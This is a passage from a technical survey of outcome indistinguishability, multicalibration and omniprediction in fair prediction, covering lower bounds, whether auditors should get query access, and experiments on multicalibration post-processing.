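Seeing the predictions can already help the board tell real records from simulated ones. Suppose the program is the predictor that assigns 1 or 0 to people whose true probability is 0.5. Without the predictions, the board sees about half of the patients survive in either set of records. If it also sees the predictions, it can count the patients who died after a prediction of 1. They make up about a quarter of the real records and none of the simulated ones.

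Queries are useful only if they help the board decide whether an outcome is real. For example, the board might find that changing a patient's postcode changes the prediction. That may be a good reason to object to the program, but it does not violate OI, because the board would find the same thing whether the outcomes were real or simulated.

Queries give the board extra power because it can choose them after seeing the case. Suppose instead that it can query the program only before it receives any patients' files, and can keep only t bits of notes. Dwork and colleagues prove that it then has no more power than with sample access, even if it has unlimited computing power while making the queries. For each possible set of notes, one can add to the class a distinguisher with those notes built in, and a predictor that fools all of these also fools the board. This makes the class 2^t times larger,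 but the data needed to train the predictor grow only with the logarithm of the class size.

The definition gives the distinguisher one case at a time, while a real board would study many files together. For boards that can make queries, Dwork and colleagues show that a tolerance of ε/m on single files guarantees a tolerance of ε on m files. This is because replacing real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, changes the board's behavior by at most ε/m with each replacement. For a tolerance of 0.05 on 100 files, a tolerance of 0.0005 on each file is enough.

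### From groups to distinguishers and back

No-access OI is equivalent to multiaccuracy. Each group S defines a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the case belongs to S and the outcome is yes. Its advantage is the group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between the group's average prediction and average true probability. For the group with five years in work, the flat score gives an advantage of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, as before. If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, a tolerance of αγ on these distinguishers guarantees multiaccuracy with tolerance α.

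Conversely, each distinguisher A defines one group of cases where it would answer 1 if the outcome were yes, and another where it would answer 1 if the outcome were no. For the distinguisher with an advantage of 0.3 against the flat score, the first group is people with five years in work and the second is everyone else. The advantage of A is never larger than the sum of the gaps in its two groups, so multiaccuracy with tolerance ε/2 on all such groups guarantees no-access OI with tolerance ε.

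Sample-access OI corresponds to multicalibration in the same way, except that the distinguishers also use the prediction. For each group S and score v, a distinguisher outputs 1 when the case belongs to S, the prediction is v and the outcome is yes, so its advantage measures the error in a single cell. The tolerance must be very small because the smallest cells that count are small. When predictions are sorted into intervals of width λ, the tolerance is α²γλ, which is 0.00005 if α and λ are 0.1 and γ is 0.05.

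For each combination of score and outcome, the cases where a distinguisher outputs 1 form a group. With ten score levels and two outcomes, each distinguisher gives 20 groups. Multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 on all of these groups guarantees sample-access OI with tolerance ε. Converting 1,000 distinguishers produces 20,000 groups, but the data needed depends on the base-2 logarithm of the count, which rises only from about 10 to about 14.

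Deciding whether someone belongs to one of these groups takes about as much computation as running the distinguisher. Multicalibration on groups that simple computations can identify therefore protects against any simple analysis of files, scores and outcomes, including analyses that don't involve groups or averages. The guarantee covers only analyses in the chosen class, and it doesn't cover auditors who can also query the predictor.

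### How large the predictor has to be

The correction loop from multicalibration, with distinguishers in place of groups, constructs predictors for all four versions. If a distinguisher A has an advantage Δ, counted as positive when A answers 1 more often on real outcomes, the loop adds (Δ/2) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) to each prediction. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least 3ε²/4. Because this error again starts at no more than 0.25, the loop makes at most 33 corrections when ε is 0.1.

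The resulting predictor gets larger as the distinguishers get more access. In the table, s is the size of one distinguisher's circuit, not counting its queries; q is the number of queries it makes; and d is the number of bits in a file.

| Version | What the distinguisher has | Equivalent condition | Size of a predictor that fools the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Case and outcome | Multiaccuracy | O(s/ε²) |
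| Sample access | Also the prediction for the case | Multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | Also q queries about any cases | None known | s·q^{O(1/ε²)} |
| Code access | Also the code, with computing power polynomial in its length | None known | d^{2^{O(1/ε²)}} |

With sample access or less, each correction adds two copies of the distinguisher to the predictor, one for each possible outcome, plus some arithmetic. This adds at most 3s, so the final size is at most about 100s when ε is 0.1. This bound looks much better than those for multicalibration only because ε is measured across the whole population. At the tolerance of 0.00005 that guarantees multicalibration in the example above, the limit on corrections is about 130 million, compared with 50,000 from the direct argument for multicalibration.

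Under oracle access, Dwork and colleagues let the distinguishers query the current version of the predictor in each round, which avoids circularity. Any advantage a distinguisher has against that version gives a correction toward the true probabilities, so the loop still ends. But the corrected predictor has to include a copy of the previous version for every query. It runs the distinguisher twice and also keeps the old prediction, so each round multiplies the size by about 2q + 1, where q is the number of queries per run. For ten queries and 33 rounds, the bound exceeds 10^43 times s.

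Code access makes the predictor's size grow faster, because a longer program also allows a more thorough analysis. If the distinguishers' size can grow as the square of the code's length, each correction roughly squares the predictor's size, and three corrections take it from a thousand gates to 10^24. If the distinguishers' size grows only as about the square root of the code's length, the bound on the predictor's size falls to O(s/ε⁴). The growth therefore comes mostly from how much computing the auditor can do with the code, rather than from access to the code itself.

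None of these bounds depend on how complicated the true probabilities are. For N distinguishers, Hu and colleagues cite a bound on the number of cases proportional to log(N/εδ)/ε⁴, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Leaving out constants, a million distinguishers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require about 190,000 cases. They replace log N with the class's *fat-shattering dimension*, a measure of its richness that can be finite even when the class is infinite. Rothblum, one of OI's originators, notes in the survey *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that the logarithmic dependence holds for all four versions. Queries therefore increase the size of the predictor, but not the order of the number of cases needed to train it.

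### Using the predictor to test itself

Dwork and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no construction can avoid some exponential growth. In their proof, a distinguisher that can query the predictor uses it to do most of the computation needed to test it.

The proof uses the problem of counting *cliques*, sets of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another. Counting triangles, which are cliques of three, takes at most about n³ steps in a network of n nodes, but known methods for counting cliques of size k take a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Many researchers believe that no method can be much faster.

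Dwork and colleagues construct an artificial population of networks and divide it into equal parts. The outcome depends on the number of triangles in the first part, on the number of four-cliques in the second, and so on. The first distinguisher counts the triangles and outputs 1 if the outcome is correct. Real outcomes are always correct, so a predictor can fool this distinguisher only by giving nearly correct predictions for most networks in the first part.

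The second distinguisher has to check outcomes that depend on four-cliques, which it doesn't have enough computing power to count directly. Each four-clique that contains a given node corresponds to a triangle among that node's neighbors, so the distinguisher can query the predictor about these triangles for every node, add up the answers and divide by four. It divides by four because the sum counts each four-clique once for each of its members. In a network of five nodes that are all connected to each other, each node's four neighbors form four triangles, so the sum is 20 and dividing by four gives the correct count of five.

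To fool the second distinguisher, the predictor must also be right about four-cliques, and the third distinguisher can use those answers to check five-cliques. Each distinguisher needs little computation because it goes only one step beyond what the predictor can already do. By the last part, the predictor has to count the largest cliques, though no distinguisher has counted them on its own.

The predictor only has to be right about most networks, and its errors could accumulate along the chain. To handle these errors, the distinguishers convert each network they query into several random-looking ones, on which the predictor is usually right, and combine the answers. Outcomes also have to be yes or no, so each outcome in the population is the parity of a random selection of the count's binary digits. A distinguisher can recover the whole count from these parities with a few more queries.

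For cliques of about 30 nodes, the construction needs about 30 distinguishers, each taking roughly n³ steps, and a tolerance ε of 1/3,000. If the fastest known methods for counting cliques are the best possible, any predictor that fools these distinguishers takes at least about n²⁰ steps. If distinguishers of size roughly n³ can't query the predictor, a predictor of size roughly n³/ε², or 9 million × n³, is enough to fool them.

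In general, the lower bound on the predictor's size is d^{Ω(1/ε)}, where Ω means "at least proportional to", and the construction gives an upper bound of d^{O(1/ε²)} for distinguishers of polynomial size. Both bounds are exponential in 1/ε, but their exponents don't match.

A second proof relies on a weaker and more widely held assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to random numbers, and PSPACE is the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Dwork and colleagues use a similar chain of problems, ending with one of the hardest in PSPACE, to show that for some populations no polynomial-time predictor can fool a certain collection of polynomial-time distinguishers. This result is weaker because the true outcomes may take exponential time to compute and the tolerance has to shrink as the files get longer.

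These results are unusual for the theory of indistinguishability because fooling weak observers can take nearly as much computation as computing the true outcomes. In most of that theory, the computation needed to imitate something depends on how powerful the observers are, not on how complicated the thing is.

### The argument for query access

Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use risk scores, as they often do in the United States, auditors should at the very least be able to query the algorithm, not only see its past predictions. Rothblum repeats the argument with the condition that it holds "given a fixed computational bound".

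That condition matters because an auditor with enough computing power could count the cliques directly and check the outcomes without any queries. Queries let a weak auditor use the predictor's computing power instead. The argument is therefore strongest where a bank or software vendor has far more computing power than its regulator, which is probably the usual situation.

The proof also depends on a specially constructed population, in which outcomes in one part determine outcomes in another by exact arithmetic. It does not show that repayment or reoffending has such a structure, so queries may help much less there. This casts doubt on how much query access helps, but it is no reason to refuse it, since queries can't make the auditor weaker.

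If regulators did grant such a right, a demonstration before the auditor receives the records would not be enough, since queries made in advance add nothing to sample access. The bank would also have to answer with the predictor it actually uses. The theory assumes that it does, but a bank that recognized the auditor's queries could answer them with a different and better program.

Failing a stricter audit is also weaker evidence of fault. In the clique construction, no efficient predictor passes, so an auditor with query access would reject even the best predictor a bank could feasibly run. The argument does not extend to code access. The size bound for code access is larger, but it is only an upper limit, so it does not by itself show that reading the code reveals more than querying the program.

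Access to the predictor may matter less than access to information about people, because poor files on them limit OI just as they limit multicalibration. Rothblum notes that files may be adequate for most people but lack important information about a protected group. More detail does not always help. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine whether they will repay a loan.

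One suggestion is to extend the files over time. When new information becomes available, the learner adds it to the files, adds distinguishers that use it, and resumes the corrections from the existing predictor. The limit on the total number of corrections still applies.

### Other kinds of outcome and links to pseudorandomness

The definition also allows more than two outcomes. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) let the predictor assign a probability to each of ℓ possible outcomes, such as repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting. The distinguisher receives either an outcome drawn from those probabilities or a real one. The number of possible predictions grows exponentially with ℓ. Apart from smaller factors, their method needs about log N + (1/ε)^ℓ cases for N groups, compared with log N × (ℓ/ε)^{4ℓ} for an earlier method.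 For three outcomes and ε = 0.1, the term (1/ε)^ℓ is 1,000.

OI also resembles the theory of *pseudorandomness*, which studies simple deterministic procedures whose output looks random to efficient observers. Dwork and colleagues note that OI reverses the roles, since an OI predictor is a simple random model that imitates a world that may be complicated and fully determined.

Part of OI is older than multicalibration. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024), multiaccuracy is the same as a condition that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan studied in 2009. They proved that, for any function and any class of tests, some combination of O(1/ε²) tests from the class produces an imitation of the function that none of the tests can distinguish from the original. The 2024 paper uses multicalibration to strengthen several theorems that follow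 from this result. One of them shows that every function that is somewhat hard to compute has a set of inputs on which its values look random. The stronger version divides the inputs into a small number of pieces and finds such a set in each large enough piece, whether or not the function is hard.

Cryptography has a similar result, the *leakage simulation lemma*, about when a few leaked bits of a secret can be faked convincingly. If the leaked bit is the outcome, the faking procedure is a multiaccurate predictor. Dwork, Lin and colleagues use a known limit on such procedures to show that no small predictor can fool all polynomial-sized distinguishers in general. Pseudorandom generators, by contrast, can be smaller than the distinguishers they fool.

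Yet the construction for code access produces predictors that fool distinguishers larger than themselves, since those distinguishers must be large enough to read the predictor's code. *Supersimulators* (2025) points this out and explains why it doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Those results fix the size of the distinguishers in advance and then choose a function that no smaller predictor can imitate, whereas *Supersimulators* lets their size depend on the function. One can start with a small predictor, test it against somewhat larger distinguishers, correct it if it fails, and repeat with still larger distinguishers. As in the correction loop, the failures must eventually stop. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) counts at least three earlier arguments that a predictor must always be larger than the distinguishers it fools.

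## Omnipredictors and objectives chosen after training

Banks and hospitals use predictions to decide what to do. They usually choose a *loss function*, which scores how bad each action is for each possible outcome, and train a rule to minimize the average loss. Anyone who later adopts a different objective has to train a new rule, and a critic can always look for the loss function on which the existing rule does worst.

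In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proposed training one predictor that serves a family of loss functions, so that users can choose a loss function after training. In their motivating medical example, the same probability of infection might help decide whether someone may go for a stroll or work in a nursing home. Future treatments will also carry risks and benefits that nobody can foresee during training.

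### From a prediction to an action

Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. If the outcome is 1 with probability v and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is v × ℓ(1, a) + (1 − v) × ℓ(0, a). Given a prediction v, the *post-processing rule* k_ℓ chooses the action that minimizes this expected loss. It treats the prediction as the true probability and uses no other data.

Suppose a predictor gives a patient a 0.3 risk of a heart condition, and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a clinic that offers a cheap follow-up scan, a missed case has a loss of 5. Scanning the patient has an expected loss of 0.7 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the clinic scans. It should scan any patient whose risk p satisfies 5p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/6. For a surgeon considering a risky procedure, a missed case and a false alarm might have the same loss. Operating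 then has an expected loss of 0.7 and waiting has 0.3, so the surgeon waits, and would operate only if the risk were above 1/2.

An *omnipredictor* is defined by a family L of loss functions, a class C of rival rules that map cases to actions, and a tolerance ε. For every loss ℓ in L, it must satisfy

E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ min_{c ∈ C} E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

An omnipredictor stays the same for every loss, even though the best competing rule can differ from one loss to another. The true probabilities p* are an omnipredictor for every family of losses and every class of competing rules, but nobody can learn them in general.

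Adjusting a rule trained for one loss usually doesn't make it work for another. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The clinic should act when 5x₁ exceeds x₂, and the surgeon when x₁ exceeds x₂. The boundaries are straight lines with different slopes, so changing the cut-off cannot turn the best linear score for one into the best for the other.

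The main theorem in *Omnipredictors* is that a predictor multicalibrated on C is an omnipredictor for all *convex* losses that do not change too abruptly with the action. With a convex loss, the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. Among cases that share a prediction v, multicalibration makes a rival's action nearly uncorrelated with the outcome, so replacing the rival's actions with their average would raise its loss very little, if at all. Since no constant action does better on these cases than k_ℓ(v), the rival can do only slightly better, if at all.

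The excess loss is at most 2αB, where α is the multicalibration error and B is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the action. For the clinic, B is 5, so the excess is at most 0.1 when α is 0.01, which is a tenth of the loss from a false alarm.

### The proof through simulated outcomes

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument that also covers non-convex losses. The argument uses the simulated outcomes from OI, with distinguishers that measure losses.

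1. The suggested action k_ℓ(p(x)) has the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes, to within ε. This condition is called *decision OI*.
2. Each rival rule also has the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes, to within ε. This is *hypothesis OI*.
3. On simulated outcomes the suggested action is the best possible, because the predictor's probabilities are the true ones there.
4. The suggested action's real loss is therefore at most its simulated loss plus ε, which is at most any rival's simulated loss plus ε, which is at most that rival's real loss plus 2ε.

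*Loss OI* is a slightly weaker condition, implied by the first two together. It requires the difference between a rival's loss and the suggested action's loss to be the same on real and simulated outcomes, and it is enough for omniprediction.

The bank's flat score of 0.5 fails the second condition. Suppose lending to a defaulter costs 3 and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 2, which gives the cut-off of 0.6. The bank refuses everyone and loses 1 per borrower on average, on both real and simulated outcomes, so decision OI holds. A rival that lends only to people with five years in work loses 0.5 on real outcomes. On simulated outcomes, where those people repay only half the time, it loses 1.25, so it looks worse than refusing everyone when it is actually better.

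The first condition fails for the predictor that assigns 1 or 0 at random to people whose true probability is 0.5. The clinic trusts these predictions, so it scans the patients assigned 1 and doesn't scan those assigned 0. It expects a loss of 0 but loses an average of 1.5 per patient, whereas scanning everyone would lose 0.5.

### Why calibration and multiaccuracy are enough

The outcome affects the loss of an action a only through ∂ℓ(a) = ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a), the additional loss when the outcome is 1 rather than 0. Replacing simulated outcomes with real ones changes the average loss of any rule a(x) by exactly E[∂ℓ(a(x)) × (y − p(x))].

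For the suggested action, ∂ℓ depends only on the prediction. If the predictor is calibrated, y − p(x) averages 0 among cases with the same prediction, so the change is 0. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this property "no surprises", because users' average loss matches what the predictions led them to expect.

For a rival c, replacing outcomes simulated from p with real ones changes the expected loss by E[∂ℓ(c(x)) × (y − p(x))], where ∂ℓ(c(x)) = ℓ(c(x), 1) − ℓ(c(x), 0). Multiaccuracy on the functions ∂ℓ(c(x)) requires this change to be small. If c is a yes-or-no rule, ∂ℓ(c(x)) takes one value on the group where the rule acts and another on everyone else, so multiaccuracy on that group and on the whole population keeps the change small for any bounded loss.

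Calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration only across the whole population, is therefore enough for loss OI with yes-or-no rivals. It is also enough for real-valued rivals when the loss comes from a generalized linear model, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, because ∂ℓ(a) is then −a. Other losses need multiaccuracy on a richer class, such as the groups of cases whose rival score falls in a narrow interval.

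Calibrated multiaccuracy can require far fewer searches for violations than multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm alternates between correcting multiaccuracy and recalibrating, and both steps reduce the same squared error. If each search returns a rule with a correlation of 0.1, and the tolerance is also 0.1, the best bounds they compare are on the order of 100 searches for calibrated multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

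Decision makers don't need full calibration. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, replace it with *proper calibration*. A loss is *proper* if reporting the true probability minimizes it, and any loss becomes proper once users apply the post-processing rule. Every proper loss is a mixture of the losses from simple decisions with a cut-off. The predictor's errors therefore need to average out only over all the cases on one side of each cut-off, so small errors at neighboring predictions can cancel.

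### Omniprediction without accuracy

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026) that omniprediction does not guarantee fairness, although multicalibration and calibrated multiaccuracy both lead to it. An omnipredictor's average prediction can be wrong even over the whole population.

Moving a prediction toward the true probability never increases the expected loss of the action it suggests, whatever the loss function. So if q is an omnipredictor, so is every predictor whose value for each case x lies between q(x) and the true probability p*(x). The moves can be large for some cases and zero for others, and they need not balance.

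In their example, a file is a random string of bits, and the outcome is yes exactly when the number of ones is odd. Each rival can read only one bit, which reveals nothing about the outcome. A constant prediction of 1/2 is multicalibrated for these rivals and is therefore an omnipredictor for convex losses. If the prediction is raised to 1 wherever the outcome is yes and left at 1/2 elsewhere, it is still an omnipredictor, but its average is 3/4 and only half of the outcomes are yes. The same thing happens for any class of rivals if some yes-or-no function is sufficiently unpredictable to them.

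The argument has an unpleasant application to lending. Suppose the hundred borrowers divide into groups A and B, each with 25 good borrowers and 25 bad ones, and the rival rules can depend only on group membership. The flat score is then an omnipredictor. A lender that knows more about its borrowers could make the following changes.

| Borrowers | True probability | Flat score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
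| Group A, good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Group A, bad | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B, good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B, bad | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Every change is toward the truth, so the altered score is also an omnipredictor. It is calibrated overall, because the 50 people who score 0.5 repay half the time. But the average score is 0.65 in group A and 0.35 in group B, even though both groups repay at the same rate. At a cut-off of 0.6, the bank lends to every good borrower in A and to nobody in B.

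Omniprediction limits the average loss of whoever uses the predictions, but it guarantees nothing to the people being scored. A regulator who wants a guarantee for them has to require multiaccuracy or multicalibration directly, or loss OI, which the altered score fails.

Loss OI does carry a group guarantee, because Casacuberta and colleagues also show that it is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Their proof uses a *neutral action*, whose loss does not depend on the outcome. For the bank, lending with probability 0.4 is neutral, since its average loss is 1.2 whether the borrower would default (0.4 × 3) or repay (0.6 × 2). If the rivals include the neutral action, any discrepancy in the comparison with it must come from the suggested action, because the neutral action's loss is the same on real and simulated outcomes. Loss OI with tolerance α therefore implies decision OI with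 tolerance α. Adding back the suggested action's loss gives hypothesis OI for every other rival, with tolerance 2α.

If a loss has no neutral action, subtracting a term that depends only on the outcome can give it one without changing any decisions. The equivalence is therefore quite general, but loss OI shares the main limit of calibrated multiaccuracy, which lets errors at the same score cancel between groups.

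Since omniprediction requires less than loss OI, simpler predictors may achieve it. A *single-index model* computes one weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability with a non-decreasing function, as logistic regression does. Gopalan and colleagues showed that such a model can't in general be both calibrated and multiaccurate, and took this to rule out omniprediction too. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such model is enough for exact omniprediction when the range of actions is bounded and the learner knows the full distribution. The previous construction needed on the order of 1/ε² models.

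### Many losses and many groups

The people who use a hospital's predictions differ in which patients they care about and in what they need. An intensive-care doctor may need the right yes-or-no call for patients with one condition, while an actuary wants accurate probabilities for an age group. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) seek one predictor that does nearly as well as the best rival for every loss within every group. The excess loss they allow in a group is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of the population.

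*Omnipredictors* showed earlier that a predictor multicalibrated on decision trees of depth d₁ + d₂ is an omnipredictor, relative to trees of depth d₂, within any group that a tree of depth d₁ can pick out. The error bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so for a group that makes up 4 percent of patients it is 25 times larger than for the whole population, compared with 5 times under panprediction.

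To get the better bound, Balakrishnan and colleagues require the errors to average out, within each group, over all cases where the prediction is below one cut-off and a rival's score is below another. Every standard loss can be broken down into simpler losses that each use a single cut-off, so the amount of data needed does not depend on the number of losses and grows only with the logarithms of the numbers of groups and rivals.

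Panprediction adds groups to omniprediction, but it is still a guarantee about losses and does not require scores to be accurate for each group. The altered score in the lending example satisfies it for groups A and B, because the bank's loss within each group is no higher than with the flat score.

Recent work has nearly eliminated the extra data needed to serve many objectives. Minimizing a single loss takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. The table shows how the number of cases grows as ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the rival class.

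| Result | Guarantee | Cases | Fixed score for each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalan and colleagues | Omniprediction through calibrated multiaccuracy | 1/ε¹⁰ | Yes |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | Omniprediction for nearly all bounded losses | 1/ε² | No |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Panprediction | 1/ε² | No |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Panprediction | 1/ε³ | Yes |
| Noarov and Roth | Omniprediction and panprediction | 1/ε² | Yes |

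At ε = 0.01, the first rate gives 10²⁰ cases and the last gives 10,000. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, independently reached 1/ε² with fixed scores for proper losses. They also show that going through calibration requires more cases, because calibration favors a few distinct scores while multiaccuracy needs varied ones. Achieving both takes at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 cases, or 100,000 at ε = 0.01, and multicalibration takes even more.

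According to Casacuberta and colleagues, the gap appears only if one measures calibration by summing the absolute errors at every prediction. With proper calibration, loss OI also takes about 1/ε² cases, so the fairness it brings need not require extra data.

### What an adversary can still exploit

Omniprediction blocks one kind of gaming, in which a critic sees the finished predictor and then picks the loss that makes it look worst. For any loss in the family, no rival in the class beats the predictor's suggested actions by more than ε on average.

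The critic must choose one loss for everybody, but *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) studies a stronger adversary, who can pick a new loss and a new rival for each predicted value. In the earlier example, two equal groups are split evenly between scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The true probabilities at those scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in group A, but 0.4 and 0.6 in group B.

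When both kinds of lending error have equal costs, the bank lends at 0.6, refuses at 0.4, and loses 0.4 on average. Any fixed rule based only on group loses 0.5. But an adversary who lends only to A among people scoring 0.6, and only to B among people scoring 0.4, loses 0.3. The score is therefore an omnipredictor relative to group-based rules, but the bank still loses more than this adversary. Withstanding such adversaries is provably equivalent to multicalibration, up to changes in the tolerance, so the audit-and-correct algorithm provides this protection without modification.

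The timing of the critic's choice matters more when cases arrive one at a time and an adversary may set the outcomes. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, prove that no forecaster can then do well on every bounded proper loss, even compared with only two rivals, one that predicts x for a case with feature x and one that predicts x + 1/4.

The outcomes in their construction are coin tosses, which nobody can forecast. The adversary chooses each new feature based on the tosses so far, so that in the end some cut-off for one of the rivals separates all the yes cases from the no cases. A critic who picks that cut-off after seeing the outcomes gives the rival a perfect record, and the forecaster's total loss over T cases is worse than the rival's by at least T/12. The construction fails with a fixed population, because a cut-off that fits past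 coin tosses will not fit new ones.

Smoother losses allow a smaller excess loss in the online setting. For squared loss and logarithmic loss, one forecaster can keep the excess constant however long the sequence. For all *mixable* proper losses, a broad family that includes both, the best possible excess grows as T^(1/3), where T is the number of cases. That is about 100 for a million cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

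An omnipredictor's guarantee does not cover rivals outside the comparison class C. In the example with strings of bits, a rule that counts the ones is right every time, while the constant prediction of 1/2 leads to decisions that are wrong half the time. Gibbs and Tibshirani bound the excess loss relative to every possible rule. If D is the average absolute difference between the predictions and the true probabilities p*, the largest excess loss over bounded proper losses is between D²/210 and 2D. Omniprediction against unrestricted rivals thus amounts to learning p*. With ten features and only an assumption that the probability changes smoothly with them, D can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/12) with n cases, so reaching 0.1 could take about 10¹² cases. A user with better information or a richer model than those in C can therefore beat an omnipredictor by a wide margin, and a maker who chooses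 C also determines how strong the rivals covered by the guarantee are.

The proof also assumes that actions don't affect outcomes. But a bank that charges more to borrowers with low scores may cause some of them to default, and the rival rule would have produced different defaults. In that case, comparing the two rules on one set of recorded outcomes doesn't show which is better. Extending loss OI to this setting requires further assumptions about how outcomes respond to actions.

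## Experiments on trained models

The practical benefit of the correction algorithm depends on how far ordinary trained models are from being multicalibrated. Most models learn by minimizing an average loss, and theorists have argued both that this neglects subgroups and that it calibrates the model on most of them. Several teams have measured multicalibration error on real data, and their results vary with the type of model, the amount of data and the choice of groups.

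### Whether ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first large comparison in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They trained more than a thousand models on five tabular datasets, covering incomes, bank marketing, credit card defaults, mortgage applications and medical visits, and applied multicalibration algorithms to the models over 40,000 times. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups from attributes such as race, sex, age and education, sometimes combining two attributes. Every group made up more than 0.5 percent of the data.

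Ordinary training uses all the available data to fit the model. Recalibration holds some back to adjust the finished scores, for example by *isotonic regression*, which converts scores to probabilities using the same non-decreasing function for every group. Multicalibration algorithms also need held-back data, usually much more. Hansen and colleagues tested the audit-and-correct algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a family of algorithms from Haghtalab and colleagues based on repeated two-player games.

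The experiments measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies in each group. The table shows the gap in the worst group for predictions of medical visits, using data from a survey of about 11,000 people.

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Audit-and-correct | Haghtalab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
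| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the neural network, the random forest or logistic regression. The other three models produce poor probabilities after ordinary training, and the algorithms helped them much more. Isotonic regression gave naive Bayes most of the same improvement.

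The audit-and-correct results are identical for all six models, including the accuracy of 83.5 percent. Hansen and colleagues allowed settings that reserve all the training data for the correction, so the best setting probably discarded the trained model and started from nothing. The neural network alone was 86.4 percent accurate. Always answering no would be about 83 percent accurate, because only about 17 percent of the outcomes are yes. A low worst-group error is therefore weak evidence that a predictor tells people apart well.

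Across the five datasets, the algorithms almost always reduced the worst-group error by 0.05 or more for the three models with poor probabilities. For the three better models, they reduced it by at most 0.01 on the income, marketing and credit card data, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on the mortgage application data. For the neural network, the worst-group error was lowest with 40 percent of the data held back, but accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than with 10 percent held back, where it was highest.

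Theory gives a reason to expect ordinary training to do well. Every correction of a group's scores reduces the squared error, and a slightly larger neural network could include that correction. So if larger networks can't reduce the error much further, no large correction can remain. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) develops this connection. However, its proof assumes idealized training, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) points out that the proof does not identify which groups a network of a given size will cover.

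The skeptical finding holds up well for a few simple groups and a model trained in good faith on adequate data. It is weaker evidence about the large group classes in the theory, which Hansen and colleagues did not test. It also gives no protection against a bank that chooses a flat score, because the benefit comes from minimizing the loss with all the available information, which such a bank avoids doing.

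Results on images and text were more favorable to correction. Hansen and colleagues tested six combinations of model and dataset, and audit-and-correct reduced the worst-group error in five of them. For a model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For one that classifies product reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7 to 84.8 percent. For a model that detects toxic comments, audit-and-correct reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

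Holding back data for the audit is hard to avoid, because a neural network usually fits its training data so closely that an auditor who reuses the data finds few errors to correct. On the credit card data, reuse often raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1 compared with holding data back. The algorithms also needed extensive tuning. A full search over settings took one to two hours per model on 100,000 cases, and many settings gave no improvement over ordinary training.

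Later work suggests that correction helps most where the initial errors are large. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports experiments on four tabular datasets, face photographs and online comments. Predictors trained without clean labels were less well calibrated than those trained on them, and correction was especially useful for the predictors trained without them.

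### Correction without a list of groups

Hansen and colleagues defined their groups by hand. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) found that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered. Their method needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself.

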